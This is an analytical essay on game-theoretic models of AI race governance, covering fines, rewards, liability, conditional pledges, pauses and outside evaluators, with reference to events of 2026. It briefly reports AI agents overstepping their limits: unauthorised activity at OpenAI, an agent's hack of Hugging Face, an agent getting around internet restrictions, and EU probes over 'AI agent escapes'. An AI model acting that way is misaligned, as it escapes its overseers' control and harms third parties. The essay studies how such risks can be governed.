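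Members of an agreement cannot fine developers who stay outside it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that an agreement among frontier laboratories does not bind other developers. If the prize for racing is more than about 0.29, the fifth developer stays out even when the other four are careful. Larger fines inside the agreement only make joining less attractive. Members would need to offer something that outsiders can't have, such as access to shared research or computing power.

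Several smaller agreements would restore some of the variety of the 2013 model, but they would require more negotiation and checking. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that laboratories can identify partners and notice violations more easily when there are few of them. But each pair still has to decide how to share intellectual property, draw up a contract without giving away secrets first, and check that the other side complies. Five developers form ten pairs, so separate agreements between every pair would require ten sets of checks, while a common inspector would deal with only five companies.

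#### Rules by jurisdiction

Different governments' rules come closer to the second condition, because one set can fail while the others remain in place. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the US government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that this oversight ended when President Trump rescinded the order. The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI remained in place, and California passed its own law on frontier developers later in 2025.

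But these jurisdictions regulate many of the same developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a state law there can directly regulate much of frontier AI development. The European Union regulates the same companies when they offer models in its market. Its power over them depends on how much that market is worth to them. If a developer would lose 0.2 by leaving, it will accept a rule that costs it 0.1, but it will leave if the rule costs it 0.25.

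Whether a jurisdiction can protect itself depends on the harm. It can reduce discrimination by hiring software used within its borders even if its neighbours do nothing, so the local model fits that case well. But it depends on other jurisdictions to protect it from a system that a company builds elsewhere and loses control of, just as a subgroup that has paid its €60 still depends on the others.

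#### One hazard at a time

Developers or governments could also make a separate agreement on each danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) discusses a similar proposal for military AI, with separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use. Powerful states might accept some of these treaties even if they would reject a single package.

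Making a separate agreement for each danger keeps more of the model's structure than the other two approaches. Each agreement can remove one danger completely, and it can last even if talks on another fail. Negotiators can also reuse an inspection method that has worked once. But the parties are the same each time, and any remaining danger may still ruin them all.

Suppose there are three independent hazards, each with a 30% chance of causing a disaster for all five developers. The total risk is about 66%. An agreement eliminating one hazard lowers it by 15 percentage points, a second agreement by 21, and a third by 30. If each agreement requires every developer to give up 20% of what it would lose in a disaster, the first isn't worth making by itself, but all three together are. Starting with one hazard therefore makes sense when the developers have to give up little or expect to make the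 other agreements later. Otherwise they may need to agree on all three at once.

Separate agreements can also work against each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to amend the treaty to limit them. An AI agreement could cause a similar problem if, for example, it prevented outside researchers from testing dangerous models by requiring companies to keep them secret.

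### The costs of one body and of several

With only a few developers, the choice between one institution and several must rest on practical considerations rather than the 2013 result. Cihon and colleagues find arguments on both sides in the history of international organisations. A central body avoids duplicate work and can have more influence over governments. Separate bodies would each need their own machine-learning experts, who are in short supply, and smaller countries and civil society groups would struggle to attend all the meetings.

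Central bodies can be slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A negotiation among the few governments that host frontier developers could avoid some of that delay. But having fewer parties doesn't solve two other problems that Cihon and colleagues warn make talks on new technologies difficult: a few states may have much more at stake than others, and companies may know much more than governments.

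Companies may also gain too much influence over a regulator, which political scientists call capture. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that several overlapping centres make capture more expensive, because more bodies have the power to block a decision. Cihon and colleagues agree that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, but add that having many bodies may favour the most powerful companies and states, which can afford to send representatives to all of them.

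Adding regulators makes a system safer if a developer needs approval from all of them, but weaker if it can choose which one to ask. Suppose there are three regulators and a developer has a 20% chance of capturing each, independently. If all three must approve a release, the developer has less than a 1% chance of capturing them all. If it needs approval from only one, it has a 49% chance of capturing at least one.

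### A regulator that taxpayers fund

A government can fund a regulator more directly, out of taxes, so that no developer can close it by withholding a contribution of 0.03. The 2013 model doesn't cover this arrangement, because in it only the players can fund an institution and only they have anything to lose. Sun and colleagues distinguish such player-funded institutions from the central ones in other models, including that of Góis and colleagues, which are assumed to exist in advance and always work.

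The public has good reason to pay for a regulator. In the earlier example, a disaster cost the five developers 1 each and everyone else 95 in total. If a regulator costs 0.06, the same as the tax on two punishers, the public gains from funding it even if it lowers the chance of disaster by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. A government that counts only a tenth of the public's losses should still pay if the reduction is about 0.6 points. Governments can still free-ride on one another's regulators, but they have less excuse to when a regulator costs so little.

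Information is harder to secure than money. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a supervisor may depend on the laboratories for access, expertise and knowledge of what they are doing, while outsiders struggle to judge whether the supervisor is doing its job. Even the laboratories may be slow to understand their own evidence. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of its agents' unauthorised activity in May 2026, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In the model, however, the institution recognises every free-rider at once. Without that certainty, a fine of 0.3 deters a developer from free-riding to save 0.1 only if the developer expects to be caught more than a third of the time.

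Public funding does not guarantee independence either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, a case in which the regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator may also hesitate to use its strongest powers. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but did not take its most drastic step before the bank collapsed in 2023.

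Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the laboratories pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ supervisors who could stop certain decisions, so that no laboratory would pay its own supervisor directly. They suggest starting with a contract and passing a law later, as happened with American banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed the examination. Membership was valuable, so the threat of expulsion gave banks a private reason to cooperate.

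Under a contract, a laboratory could still refuse to join the fund or leave when it disliked a decision, and free-riding on the institution would begin again. A compulsory levy removes that choice and still makes the industry pay. But it applies only to companies within the government's jurisdiction, so a developer abroad could benefit from the supervision without paying for it.

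## Rewards, fines and their order

A regulator with limited money can pay developers that take precautions, fine those that don't, or do one and then the other. Góis and colleagues compared these policies in a population of 50 players who met in groups of ten and copied whoever earned more. Contributing cost 0.1, and a group needed either three or seven contributors. An institution had a budget of 0.25 for each group (0.025 per member), which it could share equally among the contributors or use to take the same total from the free-riders.

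Every policy raised the long-run share of successful groups. Rewards alone did better than fines alone at low risk, and fines did slightly better at high risk. The best policy rewarded contributors until they made up half the population and then switched to fines. The combination mattered most when groups needed seven contributors and risk was low.

Simulations with a target of five contributors help explain the order. Rewards lowered the tipping point a population has to pass before cooperation spreads, and a large enough budget removed it. Fines hardly moved the tipping point, so populations spent most of their time with few contributors. But once a population had passed the tipping point, fines kept more players contributing than rewards did.

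### Dividing a fixed budget

Most of this follows from dividing a fixed sum, which works the same way with five developers as with fifty players. At 0.025 per head, five developers have a budget of 0.125:

| Contributors | Reward for each contributor | Fine for each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Contributing costs 0.1, and rewards from the budget can make that worthwhile for one contributor but not for two. Likewise, a lone free-rider pays more in fines than it saves by not contributing, but two free-riders each pay less than they save. Rewards are therefore strongest when contributors are scarce, and fines when free-riders are scarce. The two are equally strong when half the group contributes. Splitting the budget between them is never better than spending it all on the stronger one.

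Góis and colleagues prove a similar result for their groups. Their switching point does not depend on the risk or the threshold, because neither affects how the money is divided. It moves if one policy is more efficient than the other. For example, the switch should come earlier if each unit spent on fines takes two units from free-riders.

A budget of 0.125 is too small to start cooperation among five developers. The first would contribute for the reward, but a second would receive only 0.063 and would not contribute. A budget slightly above 0.2, or 0.04 per developer, is enough. Two developers then contribute for the reward, a third because its contribution is decisive, and the other two because of the fines. The same budget works for five imitators, at any risk, because contributors do better than free-riders at every mix of the two.

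The example also shows why switching to fines too early can be worse than switching too late. Suppose the budget is 0.21 and the regulator switches as soon as one developer contributes. Each of the other four then faces a fine of about 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 it saves by not contributing, so none joins. The lone contributor does better by stopping too, and then no one contributes. If the regulator never switches, three developers contribute, and the two who don't aren't needed.

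Góis and colleagues likewise found that when risk was low, switching from rewards to fines late did much less harm than switching early. They recommend keeping rewards longer if the regulator can't tell how many players are contributing. When risk was high, and cooperation starts more easily, switching early was slightly less harmful.

Fines matter more when every contribution lowers the risk by the same amount. In the earlier example of an even decline, contributing cost 0.25 and saved each developer 0.18, so each needed a further incentive of 0.07 to contribute. Getting all five to contribute would require a budget of 0.35 with rewards alone or fines alone, but only 0.21 with a switch from rewards to fines once half of them contribute.

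### Does a fine need a budget?

In the model, the institution spends one unit for every unit it takes from free-riders. A government instead collects money from fines, and it can use a law to threaten all five developers with the full penalty at once. Its enforcement is more likely to be limited by the number of investigators and lawyers. If an agency can pursue only one case a year, a lone careless developer is certain to be its target, but each of five careless developers has a one-in-five chance.

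A regulator that knows the developers by name can avoid this problem by announcing the order in which it will act and imposing a fine of 0.125 on the first developer on the list that doesn't contribute. Developer A contributes because otherwise it would pay the whole fine. B expects A to contribute, so B would be the one fined if it didn't, and it contributes too. The same reasoning applies to C, D and E, so the regulator never has to fine anyone. If it divided the fine equally among free-riders, it would need a total fine of more than 0.5 to start cooperation without rewards.

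This requires each developer to trust the others' reasoning, and the company at the top of the list may call the policy unfair. When California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face, a company spokesperson made a similar complaint, saying the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

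### How a race prize changes the budget

A prize for being first makes cooperation more expensive to start. Suppose the free-riders split the prize as before, a disaster destroys it, and contributors keep their rewards whatever happens. To bring in three contributors when none has yet joined, the reward budget must be above:

| Prize | Risk of 0.9 | Risk of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
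| 5 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 6.4 |

At a risk of 0.9, the regulator can stop paying once three developers contribute, because each is pivotal and none of these prizes is large enough to make it stop contributing. At a risk of 0.3, the regulator has to keep paying if the prize is above 0.86. With a prize of 5, the payments come to 2.9, which is more than half the prize and 23 times the original budget. A public that would lose 95 in a disaster could still justify the expense, since its expected loss at a risk of 0.3 is 28.5.

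Fines also have to grow with the prize. Suppose four of the five developers are careful, and each careless developer has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A fine paid before the outcome is known will stop the fifth from racing only if it exceeds 0.5 when the prize is 1, or 6.8 when the prize is 10.

### How large are real fines?

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company takes in 3% of its annual turnover in about eleven days. The €15 million limit matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €50 million it would be 30% of the year's total.

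Anthropic reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in its filing to go public, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). That figure is probably unaudited, as interim results usually are. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion and combined revenue for 2023 to 2025 at $5.0 billion.

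Under the Act, the 3% applies to turnover in the previous financial year, so the limit is low for a company growing this fast. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 would be based on its 2025 turnover and could not exceed $150 million, about 28 hours of revenue at the second-quarter rate. A full year of revenue at that rate would raise the limit to about $1.4 billion.

A fine of $1.4 billion is large compared with Anthropic's operating income but small compared with its valuation. Operating income in the second quarter was $974 million, according to Kahawatungu, and 3% of that quarter's revenue is more than a third of that income. But a company racing for a much larger market will care more about its future value. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). If the endowment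 of 1 stands for that value, the fine is about 0.001, a hundredth of the cost of contributing in the running example. That cost is not an estimate of what real precautions cost. Still, even if a fine of this size were certain, it would deter a company only from carelessness that gains it less than $1.4 billion.

The penalties in American state laws on frontier developers are much smaller. California's 2025 law allows up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eleven minutes in the second quarter. New York's RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

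California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI. It is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations, and reaching $1 billion would take 400,000 of them. Per-violation penalties can add up to large sums, as when California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

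Other remedies could matter more than fines. The Associated Press reports that California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Unlike a fixed penalty, the amount forfeited under such an order grows with the prize. If free-riders have a 50% chance of losing the whole prize this way, the prize must be twice as large to tempt a pivotal contributor to free-ride, rising from 24 to 48 at a risk of 0.9. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. For a company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost nearly seven times the maximum fine.

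### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the European Union had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's incidents. The Commission sent both companies questions and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

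Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, a developer can take risks in testing without breaking these rules as long as no model escapes.

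Detection is also uncertain. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If the Commission caught one careless developer in three and imposed the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about 1% of annual turnover, or less than four days' revenue.

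A fine may also come too late to influence a race. Under draft EU rules, several kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by stalling. But if developers expect the race to end within three years, the winner may already have its prize by the time it is fined, and a loser may be unable to pay.

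### Sanctions and rewards that change speed

In a race, losing time may matter more than losing money. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* extends the 2019 model of a race between two developers with incentives that change their speed. The extended model has no regulator. A safe developer can slow a rival that has just cut corners, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

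In the short race described earlier, where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers as a group did better with safety when the risk of disaster was above 0.33, but imitators chose safety only when it was above 0.78. Sanctions narrow that gap even when they slow the sanctioning developer as much as its target. If each loses 1 unit of speed in a race of 100 steps, the safe developer stands still and the unsafe one moves at 0.5. Under the model's formula, the risk above which imitators choose safety then falls from 0.78 to about 0.60. If sanctions are strong enough to stop both developers, it falls to 0.33.

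These results depend on the population and the scoring. A developer that stands still loses to a rival moving at a speed of 0.5. The sanction still helps safe behaviour spread because the unsafe developer takes three times as long to win, which lowers its earnings per round, while pairs of safe developers elsewhere race at full speed. Five developers in a single race have no safe pairs elsewhere to copy. For them, a sanction deters carelessness if it changes who wins or if the delay itself harms the target. In practice, a sanction should slow the target much more than the developer imposing it.

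Rewards have to meet a stricter condition, because they help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow down the giver. Suppose giving a reward slows a developer by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3. Two developers that reward each other then move at 2.5, faster than an unsafe rival, and the limit falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But developers that give rewards remain rare, because a safe developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none.

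When the risk is below 0.33, developers earn more by rushing, so cheap and powerful sanctions can reduce the group's average earnings by making too many of them act safely. The paper calls this over-regulation and finds that rewards do not cause it. It therefore recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. Another way to avoid over-regulation, described in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), is to punish only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment.

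The advice to prefer rewards when in doubt is weaker if a disaster would harm the public, whose losses the model does not include. A sanction that costs developers money when the risk is 0.2 could still be worthwhile for everyone else. Rewards also look harmless partly because safe developers in the model create no danger, however fast they go.

A sanction that slows a developer down may also make it less careful, unless it expects another sanction. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cut corners when they fell behind, and developers might do the same.

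### What could a reward be?

Governments could buy AI services only from developers that meet a safety standard. This may cost taxpayers little, because governments buy such services anyway. But the purchasing budget, like the budget of 0.125, would be split among the developers that qualify, so each one's reward shrinks as more qualify. The reward may also be small to begin with. A contract worth $1 billion a year would add only about 2% to Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter rate.

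Because chips are scarce, access to computing power could be a more attractive reward than cash for a company like Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand but roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, and expects it to need more.

Computing power is also the reward most open to the objection that rewards fund the race. A careful developer could use it to train a more dangerous model, or to make more releases, which would undo much of the benefit of its safer methods. A government could reserve the computers for safety tests, but if the developer would have run those tests anyway, the gift frees its own computers for other work.

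Governments could pay for shared safety research instead, but this wouldn't necessarily end a race. In the two-firm model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

Careless developers could fund the rewards. If each free-rider pays a charge and the contributors divide the proceeds, a charge slightly above 0.04 is enough to bring in the first two of five developers, after which the third is pivotal. Without the payments to contributors, the charge would have to exceed 0.1. The scheme adds no money to the industry, so it partly answers the objection about funding the race, although a careful developer could still spend its share on going faster. It also requires a government able to collect the charge.

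Protection from lawsuits is another possible reward. It needs no public spending in advance, but it leaves victims with more of the loss and can discourage further precautions. Suppose a developer that meets the official standard still has a 10% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 1, and an extra measure costing 0.05 would prevent the accident. If the developer bears the whole loss, the measure saves it 0.1 on average, so it takes the measure. If legal protection leaves it with a third of the loss, the measure saves it only 0.033 on average, which is less than the measure costs, so the developer skips it.

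### Liability as a penalty

Liability discourages carelessness as a fine does, and it also moves the loss from the victims to the company that caused it. A pivotal developer contributes if the risk r, times the share s of its loss that it would bear, exceeds the cost c. If carelessness also brings a fine f with probability q, the condition becomes

r × s + q × f > c

If the risk is 0.3 and a developer would bear a fifth of the loss, its expected loss is only 0.06, which is less than the cost of 0.1. With a one-in-three chance of being caught, a fine above 0.12 makes up the difference. Raising the developer's share of the loss to just over a third has the same effect.

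Liability has the advantage that nobody has to detect carelessness before it causes harm. But it works only on developers that take the danger seriously, whereas a likely fine could also persuade a developer that puts the risk at 5%.

When risk declines evenly with contributions, a developer that counts only its own saving of 0.18 won't contribute at a cost of 0.25. Liability could in principle solve this. If the developer had to compensate the other four for the danger it added, it would count 0.9 and contribute. But in the example a disaster destroys everything the developer has, leaving it nothing to pay with. Compulsory insurance could help by making developers pay for the risk in advance, as long as insurers can judge the danger and cover the loss.

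Courts can also act before a catastrophe. California argues that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance because of the danger it created, so its claim extends beyond the damage to Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that "the public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves." If that argument succeeds, a developer could face a large bill for a near miss while it still has the money to pay.

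## Pledges, pauses and inspection

Fines and lawsuits need a government or a court. Developers that know one another can instead each promise to hold back as long as the others do, and then check that the promises are kept. Players in the climate models can't do this, because each new group is drawn at random from a large population and doesn't know whether a player let its last group down.

### When a conditional promise holds

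Suppose the developers have agreed to hold back, and each will return to racing if it learns that another has broken the agreement. A developer that breaks it secretly gains g in every period until the others find out, which takes L periods. After that nobody holds back, and the developer is worse off by v in every period than if it had kept its promise. If it gives a payoff in the next period a weight of d compared with the same payoff now, its gains add up to g(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) and its losses to v d^L/(1 − d). It keeps the promise if

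g(1 − d^L) ≤ v d^L

Suppose d is 0.9, g is 0.2 and v is 0.1. If the others take three periods to discover a broken promise, the left side is 0.054 and the right side is 0.073, so the developer keeps its promise. If they take four periods, the left side is 0.069 and the right side is 0.066, so the developer gains by breaking it.

The number of periods a breach can stay hidden before restraint fails (the limit on L) depends on how large the gain from leaving (g) is compared with the loss if the others then stop contributing (v). When risk declined evenly and contributing cost 0.25, a developer that left a group of five contributors gained 0.07, and it lost 0.65 if the others then stopped contributing. If the developers repeat this game every period, restraint survives even when a breach stays hidden for 22 periods. A prize of 0.3 for free-riders raises the gain to about 0.32 and cuts the limit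 to ten periods.

An inspector may also find a breach early, late or never. If the inspector has a chance q of catching it in each period, the developer keeps its promise when g(1 − d) ≤ v d q. With the first set of numbers, q must be at least 22%.

Both conditions become harder to meet as the race nears its end, because a developer that breaks its promise may never suffer the losses. If the race has a fixed chance of ending after each period, d is 0.9 times the chance that it continues:

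| Chance that the race ends after each period | Weight on the next period (d) | Longest delay in detection at which restraint holds | Lowest sufficient chance of catching a breach in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3 periods | 22% |
| 5% | 0.855 | 2 periods | 34% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 1 period | 47% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1 period | 78% |
| 30% | 0.63 | None | None |

These figures leave out any chance that the breach itself wins the race, which would increase g.

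A known end date is worse still. A breach that stays hidden for three periods is worth making unless at least 13 periods of lost restraint follow, so a developer with only 15 periods left would break its promise. If the others foresee that, they expect no restraint in the last 15 periods and so have no reason to keep the agreement in the period before. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, and the agreement fails from the start. This holds only where a developer gains by free-riding. A pivotal developer that would bring the danger on itself by leaving has no reason to leave, even in the last period.

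Fast detection also makes it practical to forgive a breach. If the other developers notice a breach after one period, three periods without restraint are enough to deter it, and the developers can then resume restraint. This helps when an inspector sometimes raises a false alarm.

### Sanctions only for those who promised

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the two-developer race described earlier, in which unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Before racing, each developer can offer to work safely throughout, and the commitment takes effect only if both make the offer. If one then works unsafely, the other or an outside institution may slow it down. Nobody may punish a developer that refused to commit.

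This exemption prevents over-regulation in the model when the risk of disaster is below 0.33 and developers earn more by rushing. Developers that openly refuse to commit then do best, and others copy them. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the risk. Han and colleagues consider this important because the dangers of a new technology may become clear only after wide adoption.

When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would be better off working safely, but imitation leads them away from it. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy is to commit to safety and punish partners that cheat. In the upper part, and at still higher risks, the most successful strategy is to work safely without making any promise.

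A developer that commits and punishes also races if its partner has not committed. In a short race, it and a developer that refuses and races therefore each earn (1 − p)s/2 when they meet, where p is the risk of disaster and s is the speed of unsafe work. When two developers that commit and punish meet, both work safely and each earns 1/2. Leaving aside any cost of making the promise, this type does better than those that refuse and race whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. Conditional promises therefore help to close the gap between what developers choose and what would be best for them as a group.

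Pledges work only if punishment works on cheats, the developers that pledge and race anyway. If an honest developer moves at speed 1 and a cheat at 1.5, a sanction that slows the punisher by 0.3 and the cheat by 1 leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, and the honest developer wins. If the sanction slows both by 1, the honest developer stands still and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive in this second case. An outside institution is not in the race, so it can slow the cheat without slowing the honest developer.

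Commitments have almost no effect when few developers make them. When a tenth of a population commits, only about 1% of random pairs contain two committed developers, and in all other pairs even the committed developers act unsafely. The first to commit loses nothing, so commitment can still spread through the model's population of 100. It cannot spread this way among five developers in a single race. If a commitment binds only when all five make it, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, it takes effect 59% of the time, and if even one refuses, the other four are not bound.

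Han and colleagues model only pairs of developers, though they expect the same lessons to hold for larger groups. They measure welfare by the developers' earnings, as in the original race model, so the freedom to refuse looks harmless. People outside the industry might disagree, because a developer that refuses can endanger them as much as one that breaks its word.

### A pause that depends on being ahead

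Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old promise was unconditional, so rivals did not have to do anything in return. The new rule depends on whether a developer has a significant lead, not on how its rivals behave. If all five developers adopted it while equally advanced, none would have to pause, even if all five would prefer a common pause. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions is closer to conditional restraint, though it requires strong evidence about all of them.

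The change is consistent with a best reply, because Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace is correct for a developer whose four rivals are all careless. But a company that wanted to copy more successful rivals or protect its revenue might make the same change and give the same argument. The policy document alone can't show which motive was decisive.

### Pauses that no rival had to match

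In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to control the pace of that automation. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each unilaterally paused some work.

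The August pauses followed the companies' own security failures, and OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that month that the company would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

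That condition concerns OpenAI's own systems. Neither company offered to stay paused if the other did, or threatened to resume if it didn't, so these episodes were not conditional restraint. A company might have paused to repair a fault that could lead to lawsuits and lost customers, or because it had raised its estimate of the danger and believed its own caution would decide the outcome. Either motive would have led to the same pause at the same time, and regulators and senators were also asking questions.

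Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain as a repair. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, adds that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic would extend it in January if progress was too slow, and that general releases of new frontier models were also on hold.

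According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. If Anthropic's restraint had depended on its rivals showing restraint too, those releases should have ended it or at least delayed the announcement. The six-week delay also went further than the February rule required, unless Anthropic believed it had a significant lead. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a large lead unlikely and a delay of that length a significant competitive disadvantage.

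Several motives for the delay remain possible. Better security protects a company's most valuable property as well as the public. If Anthropic thought that a badly aligned model would mainly endanger Anthropic, delaying was its best reply whatever Google did. The company was also about to sell shares to the public in November, which could have encouraged or discouraged a delay, since investors may value a reputation for care but dislike a late product. Amodei might also have hoped that others would follow. The public has only Anthropic's word that the training run was otherwise ready to start in November, but an evaluator inside the company could at least check that.

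### Checking before slowing down

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
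- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Limits on speed would come only with industry-wide coordination. Putting inspection first is sensible for conditional restraint because, in the repeated game, inspection shortens L, and promises that would fail with slow detection can then hold. A developer also gives up less by admitting inspectors than by slowing down, so it risks less by going first.

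OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would give evaluators such access too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed Amodei's call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

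Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to admit evaluators, and neither made its pledge conditional on the other's. Imitation of the kind in the climate models doesn't explain Altman's reply, because Anthropic's pledge was hours old and had not yet benefited the company.

### An accord without a common inspector

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, commits each company to four layers of control:

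- technical controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies promise to do this "regardless of whether this is required", so again no signatory's duty depends on what the others do. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

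The accord lacks two parts of a conditional agreement, a shared way to detect a breach and an agreed response to one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so a rival may never learn of a breach, and the accord sets no consequence if a breach is discovered. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could eventually produce a shared test and an agreed response.

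The accord also concerns controls and audits, so a company could carry out all four layers and still develop AI as fast as before. Trump said at the same event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A developer that believed him would expect a larger prize and a race that ends soon, both of which weaken restraint.

### What the evaluators can see

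The accord and the September pledges did not set the terms of access, which the companies settled in private negotiations with the evaluators. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, says Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

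Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed terms at OpenAI are those of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
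| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is too sensitive or technically infeasible to share |
| Control over publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

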